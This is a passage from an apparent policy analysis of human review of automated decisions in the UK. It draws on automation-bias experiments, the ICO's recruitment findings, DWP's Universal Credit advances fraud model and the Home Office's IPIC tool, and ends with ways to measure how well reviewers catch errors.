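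The work an override requires also matters. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants made fewer changes, so they accepted more wrong figures but spoiled fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. An employer that asks recruiters for written reasons only when they disagree with a score may likewise get fewer overrides without better decisions.

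The evidence on accountability is weaker, because most experiments test payment instead. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75p bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best on a task they did not fully understand, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped them recognise wrong outputs.

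Making reviewers accountable to their employer may not protect the applicant either. The Joint Research Centre team interviewed 13 of its participants. They saw themselves as representing their company and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the automated output. None of these experiments required reviewers to justify a decision to the person it affected, as a recruiter may have to do when a rejected applicant contests the result.

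Explanations can encourage people to accept automated outputs, whether or not the outputs are right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions under UK law, describes this as a paradox found in several earlier experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, an underwriter can look up a missed payment if the explanation gives its date, but she cannot check a list of weighted risk factors unless she can work out what the weights should have been.

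Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show both effects in one experiment. In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries each received 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone and then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites its sources. After judging whether the sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

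When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did. Apparent support therefore seems to have made physicians less likely to correct CORA's errors, although the numbers are small and physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

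Visual explanations may not be enough to stop biased AI advice from misleading human reviewers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Attention and skill over time

Short experiments are weak evidence of how someone who reviews scores every working day behaves. Wilson and colleagues' participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole study, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals made 12 choices. Frequent errors may also have kept people alert. In the emissions task, four of the seven figures used to measure performance were wrong. A reviewer whose system errs in 1% of cases would see one error in every hundred files, on average, and her attention may well fade in between.

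There is some indirect evidence that relying on AI affects motivation and learning. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people performed better while working with AI but felt less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Laux and Ruschemeier recount that, during the drafting of the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament warned that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

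Human review could gradually weaken if reviewers lose their skills. An underwriter who learned to assess loans before the software arrived can compare its suggestion with her own judgement, but her successor may have seen only files that already had a score. The risk is plausible, but none of these studies followed reviewers for months or years to see whether they became worse at finding errors.

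### When does review improve decisions?

Human review may be more accurate than a person working alone but less accurate than the system working alone. In the dermatology study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its answers.

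Other medical trials show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave randomly selected physicians access to a language model. According to *AI Consilium*, access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a later trial on patient care and a 2026 trial of diagnosis, physicians did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than AI alone. In a review, Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis, but they warned of substantial risks of bias in the studies.

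Without human review, someone rejected by software is usually left with the automated decision, so the relevant comparison for them is between a person using the system and the system alone. The medical trials give only limited support for the idea that adding a person makes such decisions more accurate. They provide less evidence about other reasons for review, such as letting the applicant supply a fact the software never had. The physicians worked from the same written case as the model, whereas a recruiter could phone the warehouse applicant about her frozen test.

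Review works better when people can check each point against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt claims that the claimant can win in court because the defendant has not responded. Participants checked whether the paperwork met the legal requirements, with or without an AI tool that pointed them to the relevant passages. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked over 25% faster. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

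Checking an address is much easier than checking a prediction. Sargeant and colleagues point out that nobody knows, when a lender makes a decision, whether the applicant will repay. The results for court papers therefore apply better to the facts behind a credit score than to the score itself.

A very accurate system can also make review look safer than it is. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. With AI, their accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) and improved in more. But the AI was wrong in just 120 observations, so they rarely had a chance to follow bad advice. In 12 observations, they adopted an AI error and their diagnosis got worse. If all 12 were among those 120, this happened in about 10% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

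Field evidence is rarer, and it suggests that the timing of human help matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an AI system dealt directly with customers but staff could take over. Staff were substantially more effective when they stepped in on their own initiative or after a technical failure than when the system called them in because a customer was already upset.

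The experiment suggests that reviewing a case after a rejection may be a poor substitute for reviewing it before, even if the same person does both. However, it involved customer service complaints rather than legal decisions, and it did not measure whether staff corrected unfair outcomes.

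## What has human review looked like in UK hiring and public services?

The ICO reported in March 2026 that most of the UK employers it spoke to believed their managers made the hiring decisions, although the managers often paid little attention to applications that software had scored low. The Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud model's scores from the officials who decide on benefit advances. This should reduce automation bias, but the department has published too little to show how accurate those officials are. Even less is public about a Home Office tool that recommends migrants for enforcement action.

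### How common is ADM?

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for its guidance, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms the figure was 10%. These figures count businesses rather than decisions. The ICO's recruitment research describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee and graduate posts. If software alone rejected the unsuccessful candidates, the survey would count one business, but about 9,900 people would have received an automated rejection.

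For finance, the impact assessment relies on a Bank of England survey. In 2024, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making. Only 2% were fully autonomous, so the Bank was using "automated decision-making" more broadly than the law does. Most of the 55% had a person somewhere in the process, but the figures do not show whether that person had any real influence. The ICO adds that 62% of the uses were of "low materiality", though it names automated credit scoring as one that can have a high impact.

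There is no comparable percentage for the public sector. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The public register, which follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud, selecting tax investigations and enforcing child maintenance. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) counted 125 records in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. Of the 125, 11 mentioned fraud. The increase shows that departments are publishing more, but they may have been using many of these tools for years. The register also includes tools that only support decisions, so its total is not a count of ADM systems.

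More fundamentally, self-reported figures miss ADM when an employer wrongly believes its managers are making the decisions. A decision counts as ADM only if nobody is meaningfully involved, and the ICO notes that many organisations therefore class their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that true ADM is uncommon because many systems retain "a level of human involvement", but some of that involvement may not be meaningful.

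Figures on checking have the same problem. In another government survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and they cover AI of every kind. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, which found that 37% of them automated rejections entirely. The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, so neither can be used to correct the other, but the 1% figure is clearly a poor guide to what happens when people apply for jobs.

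### What did the ICO find in recruitment?

The ICO first examined the companies that make recruitment software. In its 2024 audit, it found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics, and tools that inferred gender or ethnicity from names without a proper basis. It also found gaps in testing for accuracy and bias, and large pools of personal data that developers had scraped while telling candidates little about it. Many suppliers had not designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions, but the ICO noted that employers could use them that way.

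The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from over 30 employers that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers used automated tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for early-career posts, where candidates have little experience to compare.

Employers usually used the tools before a candidate had dealt with any person. Some tools scored CVs, written answers or interview transcripts. Others assessed candidates through games and psychometric tests, or used the language and tone of a video interview to predict personality. The ICO's *Key findings* records no examples of emotion detection or other AI processing of biometric data. According to the ICO, employers said that the tools made hiring faster, produced better candidates at the final stage and improved retention.

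Most employers thought they were using the tools to support decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage. The ICO nevertheless concluded that many employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

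In one of the report's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated.

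The employer had formally done much of what the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement require. The manager acted before the rejections went out, could see the underlying answers and had received training. But the manager paid too little attention, and the colours influenced what the manager focused on. If the employer measured how often the manager agreed with the red ratings, it would find near-perfect agreement, but that would not show whether the ratings were right.

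Because the manager reads only green applications, the review is also one-sided. The manager can reject a weak candidate the software overrated, but cannot find a good one it underrated. If a test froze, as the warehouse applicant's did, the software would rate the application red, and the manager would never open the answers that might reveal the fault.

The case study does not classify rejections where the manager turns down amber candidates without reading their answers. By the same reasoning, those rejections are solely automated, but the candidates cannot tell whether anyone read their answers.

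In a contrasting example, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers, and a recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers. The recruiter also has other information, such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate progresses. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. Both employers could describe their process as "a recruiter reviews the scores and makes the final decision", so a written procedure is weak evidence of what happens in practice.

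Reviewing every applicant takes a lot of staff time. If all 10,000 applicants for the 100 early-career posts completed the assessment and a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks for one person. An employer that bought the software to avoid this work has little incentive to do it. The ICO recognises this tension and says it was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

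Some employers began with yes-or-no "kill questions", for example about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, and automatically rejected anyone who gave the wrong answer. The ICO does not count these rejections as decisions, unlike other automatic rejections. This confirms that its exception for fixed rules extends to job applications.

### What did the mistake mean for candidates?

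Employers that did not think they were using automated decision-making had not put its safeguards in place. Candidates usually knew that a tool was involved, because they had taken the test or played the game. But most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed was too vague, and employers often gave only a general description or referred candidates to a supplier's policy. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a decision and obtaining human intervention, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. Candidates have less reason to use these procedures if they assume that a manager has already read their answers.

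The ICO's engagement with employers ended in January 2026, so the old Article 22 applied to the practices they described. It required controllers to have one of three grounds for ADM. Many employers relied on consent or a contract for their processing, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. If neither was valid, some employers may have had no lawful ground for their automated rejections. The ICO does not draw that conclusion. It avoided asking about lawful bases in its initial contacts because the law was about to change, and describes what it learned about them as incidental.

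Other checks that might have revealed the problem were also weak. Some employers had not completed a full data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment required before high-risk processing, and many of the DPIAs the ICO reviewed did not meet the legal minimum. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their results were fair, but a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and made sure the developer had tested the tool.

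For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO looked at employers' processes but not at outcomes or actual cases of harm. The report was not an audit or investigation, does not name employers or tools, and uses words such as "most" and "many" instead of counts. It gives good reason to distrust employers' claims that they only use decision support, but it does not estimate how many candidates received solely automated rejections, how often managers overrode a score or how many good applicants lost out. The employers volunteered, and those with the worst practices had the least reason to do so, so practices at other employers may be worse. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) sets out what the regulator now expects.

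### How does DWP check benefit advances?

People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. DWP provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Before DWP pays an advance, a machine learning model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. The register entry for the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, dates from 16 December 2025.

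An official reviews the available information for each request that the model rates as high risk, then approves or declines the advance. The official does not see the risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases, including requests that the model rated as low risk, so that officials cannot assume that every file is suspicious.

This arrangement avoids the main fault in the red, amber and green case study because officials never see a rating they could defer to, and they must find something in the evidence to justify a refusal. It does not remove every source of bias. Officials may be suspicious of every referred case if they know that these cases need a fraud check. The effect of the control cases depends on how many there are, which DWP does not state.

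The design fits awkwardly with the ICO's expectation that reviewers understand a system's logic and limitations. A recruiter needs that understanding to judge whether a score of 41 is reliable, but an official who forms her own view from the evidence needs it less. However, she does not know that software selected the case, so she cannot tell the claimant. The register entry has only "N/A" under required training and does not describe what officials must record when they approve or decline a request.

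DWP says there is no automated decision-making because a person makes every payment decision. But the same register entry compares delays for referred requests with delays for those "approved automatically". The ICO gives approving a benefit as an example of a decision with a legal effect. If software evaluates claimants and pays the low-risk ones without human review, those approvals may be ADM, even though an official is involved in every refusal. Claimants will rarely want to challenge an approval, so this matters more for the accuracy of DWP's statement than for most of the people it pays.

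### What do the fairness figures show?

The first DWP analysis of the model to attract wide attention came from a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later said DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

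The resulting fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely different groups were to be referred, and how likely those referrals were to be "correct". A value of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for a group as for the comparison group, and DWP treats values below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was "correct" |
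|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but DWP advises caution because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data. Few people aged 66 or over can claim Universal Credit.

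The figures for claimants aged 55 to 65 are more reliable and still troubling. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as the comparison group, but officials refused only 58% as large a share of the requests it referred. These claimants were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to go through the fraud check and then have their request approved. The exact ratio is 2.80 × (1 − 0.58p) ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of referrals that officials refuse in the comparison group. The ratio is about 2.9 if p is 10% and about 4 if p is 50%. DWP accepts that the model is not working as well as it should for older claimants and has said it will retrain it.

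DWP's main test is whether a group's two figures move in the same direction. It considers the result for couples good because both figures are below 1. This is generous to the model because it ignores how far apart the figures are. Couples were referred almost as often as single claimants, but their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal, which suggests that the model is much worse at picking out suspicious requests from couples.

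Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be referred, so more of those with legitimate requests faced a check. Officials refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate, which might suggest that the model applied a similar standard to both. That holds only if officials judged both groups fairly. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals favoured some nationalities when they chose between applicants. If DWP's officials were harsher on non-UK nationals, their refusals would make the model look more accurate for that group than it was.

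The main limitation of the figures is that DWP counts a referral as correct when an official refused the advance, even if the claimant was legitimate. The figures therefore measure agreement between the model and officials, and cannot show how often both were wrong. An independent check of a sample of refusals would help to distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones, as would the results of appeals.

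### How often do officials agree with the model?

DWP has published the number of refusals but not enough to calculate how often officials agreed with the model. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), then DWP's permanent secretary, told the committee that officials had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests in three years after the model identified them, directly saving less than £5 million. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year, so roughly one scored request in 400 was refused this way.

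The number of referrals is not public, because DWP withheld the scale of the tool's use from the register under an exemption in freedom of information law. Officials would have agreed with the model half the time if it referred 14,000 requests over the three years, but one time in ten if it referred 70,000. In the second case, nine claimants would have faced an unnecessary check for every request refused.

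DWP emphasises instead that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. This comparison is useful, but it does not show how many flagged claimants are innocent. If 2% of the requests in the sample were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged requests would be, and the other 94% would be legitimate. DWP also says that it built the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it drew the same fraction from each group, because if high-risk requests made up half the sample, the model could be at most twice as effective as the sample.

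DWP argues that the check has little effect on legitimate claimants. Among referred requests that officials approved, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had picked out. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a longer wait could be serious for someone who needs the advance to pay her bills. A refused claimant can appeal or ask for another advance, and refusal does not automatically end her Universal Credit claim.

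The department also considers the model necessary to fight fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims over 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. For 2024 to 2025, DWP estimates fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million. It says the model contributed to this fall, but other controls were also in place, and Schofield acknowledged that DWP had no random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. The model's small direct saving suggests that most of the improvement came from other controls or from deterrence. DWP wrote to the committee again about the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026 (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

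The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, also looked at the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP had shown the authority, partly through classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But a model that does not use nationality can still refer one nationality more often if other details of a claim are correlated with it. The published figures cannot be used to check the IMA's conclusion about EU citizens, because they combine EU citizens with everyone else who is not a UK national.

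DWP has been more open about a tool that scans claimants' messages in their online Universal Credit journals for signs that someone is at risk of harm. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that only 15.3% of the messages it flags are correctly identified, but that it catches 79.7% of those it should. The high rate of false alarms matters less than it would for a fraud check, because case managers read all two million monthly messages whether or not the tool flags them. Its mistakes can still give messages the wrong priority.

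The department is now extending machine learning to existing claims by testing a model that helps to choose which Universal Credit claims get a full review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. DWP again says that staff will always make the decisions. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab point out that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people go through one unnecessarily. DWP can use that figure as a baseline for judging the new model, though it does not measure the model's own performance.

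### The Home Office tool that recommends action against migrants

The Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to the campaign group Privacy International, it automatically identifies migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. DWP's model only selects cases for officials to assess, but IPIC also recommends an outcome, so an official has to decide whether there is a good reason to depart from it.

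That makes automation bias a greater concern. In the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely followed recommendations when every recommended candidate looked reasonable. A recommendation to take enforcement action may look just as reasonable if the file shows that the person has no current right to stay. The official might reject it only after finding something the software missed, such as a serious illness or a new application. Whether she finds it depends on her workload, her instructions and how much of the file she opens.

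On 18 August 2025, Privacy International (2025) filed a formal complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. It argues that migrants appear to be subject to ADM without adequate human review, and that they cannot challenge the tools because the Home Office does not properly inform them. The group also says the processing is large-scale and includes special category data. According to Computer Weekly, it had previously complained successfully about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

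These are allegations, qualified by the word "appear". The current automated decision-making provisions, including Article 22B's conditions for special category data, would apply if officials merely clicked through the recommendations, but not if they properly considered each case.

Outsiders have struggled to find out which description is accurate. Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests and complained to the ICO before the Home Office disclosed information about how IPIC works. The ICO, which also regulates freedom of information, decided that the Home Office could withhold the remaining redacted passages under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. The Home Office does not appear to have published how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations.

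Secrecy is a particular problem here because a migrant has a right to information under Article 22C only if the human involvement was not meaningful, and she may have no way to find out whether it was meaningful.

### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Recruitment tools | Universal Credit advances | IPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A score, ranking or colour | A fraud probability that triggers a referral | A recommended decision or enforcement action |
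| What the reviewer has | The score and often the candidate's answers | The claim, without the score or its source | A recommendation to accept or reject |
| Cases that get real attention | Often mainly the high scorers | High-risk requests and control cases | Not clear from public information |
| Published figures on agreement | None in the ICO's report | Ratios between groups and a total for refusals | None apparent |

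DWP's human review happens where it is most useful to the people who might be harmed, because DWP refuses an advance only after an official has considered it. In the ICO's research, by contrast, hiring managers often spent their time on candidates whom the software already favoured. An employer could copy this part of DWP's process by hiding the scores and giving managers a mixture of high and low scorers, but it would lose much of the time that the software saves. Reviewing only a sample would keep more of that saving, but the candidates outside the sample would not get meaningful human involvement.

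It was easier for hiring managers to agree with a red rating than to overrule it, because they could reject the candidate at a glance but had to read the answers to find a reason not to. IPIC's recommendations may have a similar effect. DWP has largely removed this problem for individual decisions, but its officials see only the cases that reach them, so they are poorly placed to notice that the model refers too many older people. That pattern is visible only in the department's statistics.

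Both departments say they withhold details because disclosure would undermine enforcement. That argument is strong for the characteristics that trigger a referral, because a fraudster could use them to avoid one. It is much weaker for the number of referrals and the share that officials reject. Those figures would show claimants and Parliament how often the model sends innocent people for a check, without showing fraudsters how to avoid being referred.

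## How can review be made substantive, and how can that be shown?

A controller can make human review substantive by giving reviewers the evidence, time and authority to reach a different result. To show that the review works, the controller has to measure how many errors reviewers catch, because the share of outputs they override is very weak evidence of this. This is expensive, so many employers with thousands of applicants would do better to admit that software makes the decision and provide the Article 22C safeguards. AI agents make the problem harder, because they can take many steps before a person sees anything.

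### What does real involvement cost?

The ICO gives employers a choice between meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate and automation with safeguards. In its example, an employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The ICO does not suggest a time per application, but a recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Ten minutes each would take about 1,667 hours, or 44 weeks. Three minutes might be enough to check a short CV, but is hardly enough to assess a set of interview answers.

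Review takes longer if the employer also uses software later in the process, because the ICO expects a person to make every decision about who reaches the next stage. If 1,000 of the applicants then recorded a video interview, reviewing each for ten minutes would add 167 hours.

Safeguards take less staff time than checking everyone, unless many people use them. Suppose a requested review takes 30 minutes, since the reviewer has to consider new evidence and reply. A three-minute check of everyone would take 500 hours, which is enough time for 1,000 requested reviews, or about one for every ten unsuccessful applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects many high-volume employers to rely on safeguards. It also observes that people are increasingly willing to exercise their data rights, often with requests written by AI, so employers should not assume that few will request a review.

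Safeguards work best if candidates can recognise a mistake. The ICO's draft guidance *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, written for the old Article 22 and now under review, describes a company that receives 20,000 applications and uses software to reject people who do not meet its minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, so it probably rejects about 20 suitable candidates. The company tells applicants what the software checks, so anyone who is rejected despite meeting the criteria has a clear reason to object.

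A candidate who gets a low score for resilience in an online game has no such reason, because she cannot tell whether the score is wrong. The ICO's example is also less useful now, because the ICO says that software applying a fixed yes-or-no requirement does not make a decision. For scores that predict suitability, the employer has to look for errors itself, whichever route it takes.

### Which design choices help?

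The ICO considered commissioning a review of technical and organisational measures that could support compliance, along with more detailed guidance on degrees of human involvement. It rated this option highly for managing risk but rejected it, mainly because it would be hard to deliver. Controllers therefore know what the ICO expects of a reviewer but have no official comparison of ways to meet those expectations. Most of the experimental evidence is also indirect.

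Reviewers could record their own view before they see the score. A recruiter who has already rated an applicant as suitable cannot simply copy a red rating, but she can still abandon her view, as some physicians did in the dermatology experiment when the AI's answer was wrong. All the physicians in that experiment answered alone first, so it does not show whether doing so helped them. Recording a view first more clearly helps the employer, which can see when a recruiter changed her mind after seeing the score and check whether she was right to. But the recruiter must fully assess every application before seeing the score, so the software saves her little time.

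Alongside the score, reviewers also need the source data, such as the application form, the bank statements or the log of a test that froze. Directing people to the relevant passages helped in the experiment with court papers, but the dermatology experiment suggests that a cited source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A reviewer should therefore be able to open the whole file and look for facts that the software left out.

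Many systems make it easier to agree than to disagree, and the emissions experiment suggests that this discourages overrides. An employer could require reviewers to cite one specific fact from the file whether they agree or disagree. This would remove the incentive to agree, but it would not make reviewers better at finding errors, and some would soon reuse the same phrases.

An employer can check with simple arithmetic whether it has allowed enough time. If it gives a recruiter 40 hours for 10,000 applications, she has about 14 seconds for each, which is enough to see a colour but not to read the answers. The pathology experiment suggested that more time will not necessarily stop people from deferring to software, so protected time is better understood as a minimum condition. A target for decisions per hour can also take that time away.

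The authority to override a system is of little use to a reviewer who expects to be penalised for using it. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system. Penalties can be informal. If a recruiter accepts a low-scoring candidate who then performs badly, her manager may remember it, but nobody will hear about a good candidate she rejected because of a low score. An employer can reduce this imbalance by checking a sample of the decisions where she agreed with the software, as well as those where she disagreed.

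Training should cover the errors that the system in use is known to make. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that general training may not be enough. An employer should concentrate on errors that reviewers need to know the rules to spot, since people in the emissions experiment usually missed these. For example, it is sensible to show recruiters past cases in which the software misread a career break, although these experiments did not test that method.

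### Can reviewers concentrate on uncertain cases?

A controller could try to direct reviewers' attention to cases in which the software's prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the reviewer decides without it. Under selective friction, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

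Both methods need a threshold. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p might be the model's estimate of the probability that a borrower will repay. Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. With a threshold of 0.88, the system would flag every applicant whose estimated probability of repaying was between about 30% and 70%.

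A flag reflects only the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the model's probabilities do not match how often people repay, a wrong prediction may have a high confidence score, and the reviewer will see no warning. The probabilities may also match repayment rates for borrowers as a whole but not for a particular group.

The legal risk arises because predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with few or incomplete records in the training data. Under selective abstention, a lender would send more of these groups' applications to an unaided loan officer, so the applicants would wait longer and their outcomes would depend more on which officer read the file.

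Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because the threshold applies to everyone and uncertainty is not a close enough substitute for a characteristic such as race. They consider indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 more likely. This occurs if a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender could say it wanted to prevent wrongful refusals, but it would have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model, adjust the thresholds for different groups or use friction instead. Adjusting thresholds by race or sex might itself be direct discrimination.

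Sargeant and colleagues regard friction as legally preferable because every applicant goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps the information in the prediction. But friction can harm the people it should protect. Suppose the model predicts that a woman will repay but adds a yellow flag, and the loan officer treats the flag as a mark against her and refuses the loan. If this happens more often to one group, the lender may again face a claim for indirect discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A small minority of decision-makers outperformed the model, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance.

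The case for friction is legal, and Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether friction improves decisions. People often misinterpret information about uncertainty, and warnings become less effective when they appear too often. Sargeant and colleagues are also sceptical of the written warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required for risk scores in criminal sentencing, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and tend to be influenced by the score even after being warned.

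Friction cannot replace involvement in the unflagged cases either, which are still solely automated if nobody reads them.

### Why does an override rate prove so little?

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong. Reviewers override 20 decisions, correcting 15 of the 80 errors (19%) and missing 65. The other five overrides change correct decisions to wrong ones, so 70 of the final decisions are wrong.

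The override rate is 2%, but it would also be 2% if the reviewers had chosen much better or much worse.

| Errors among the 20 overrides | Share of all errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0 | 60 |
| 15 | 19% | 5 | 70 |
| 10 | 13% | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 3% | 18 | 96 |

For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The ICO's older recruitment draft advises employers to record every override so that they can evaluate both the system and the reviewers. With that record, an expert could re-examine the 20 overrides and find that 15 were justified. She could not find the 65 missed errors this way, because they are among the 980 outputs that the reviewers accepted. If she also examined a random sample of 100 accepted outputs, she would find between six and seven errors on average,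 which should be enough to alert the employer.

A very low override rate is still a reason to investigate. In 2019 the ICO advised, according to Data Protection Report, that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A controller can measure how well reviewers detect errors more directly by giving them cases whose right answer it already knows. A lender could create fictitious applications, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them and mix them with the day's real files. The underwriters would know that the lender runs such tests but not which files are fictitious. The lender should not insert errors into real applications, because an applicant could be wrongly refused a loan if nobody catches the error.

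If the underwriters catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40%. The usual 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100), or roughly 30% to 50%. At the same catch rate, a test with 20 planted errors would give an interval of about 19% to 61%, and one with 400 would give about 35% to 45%. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent, so it understates the uncertainty if one tired underwriter handled most of the planted files.

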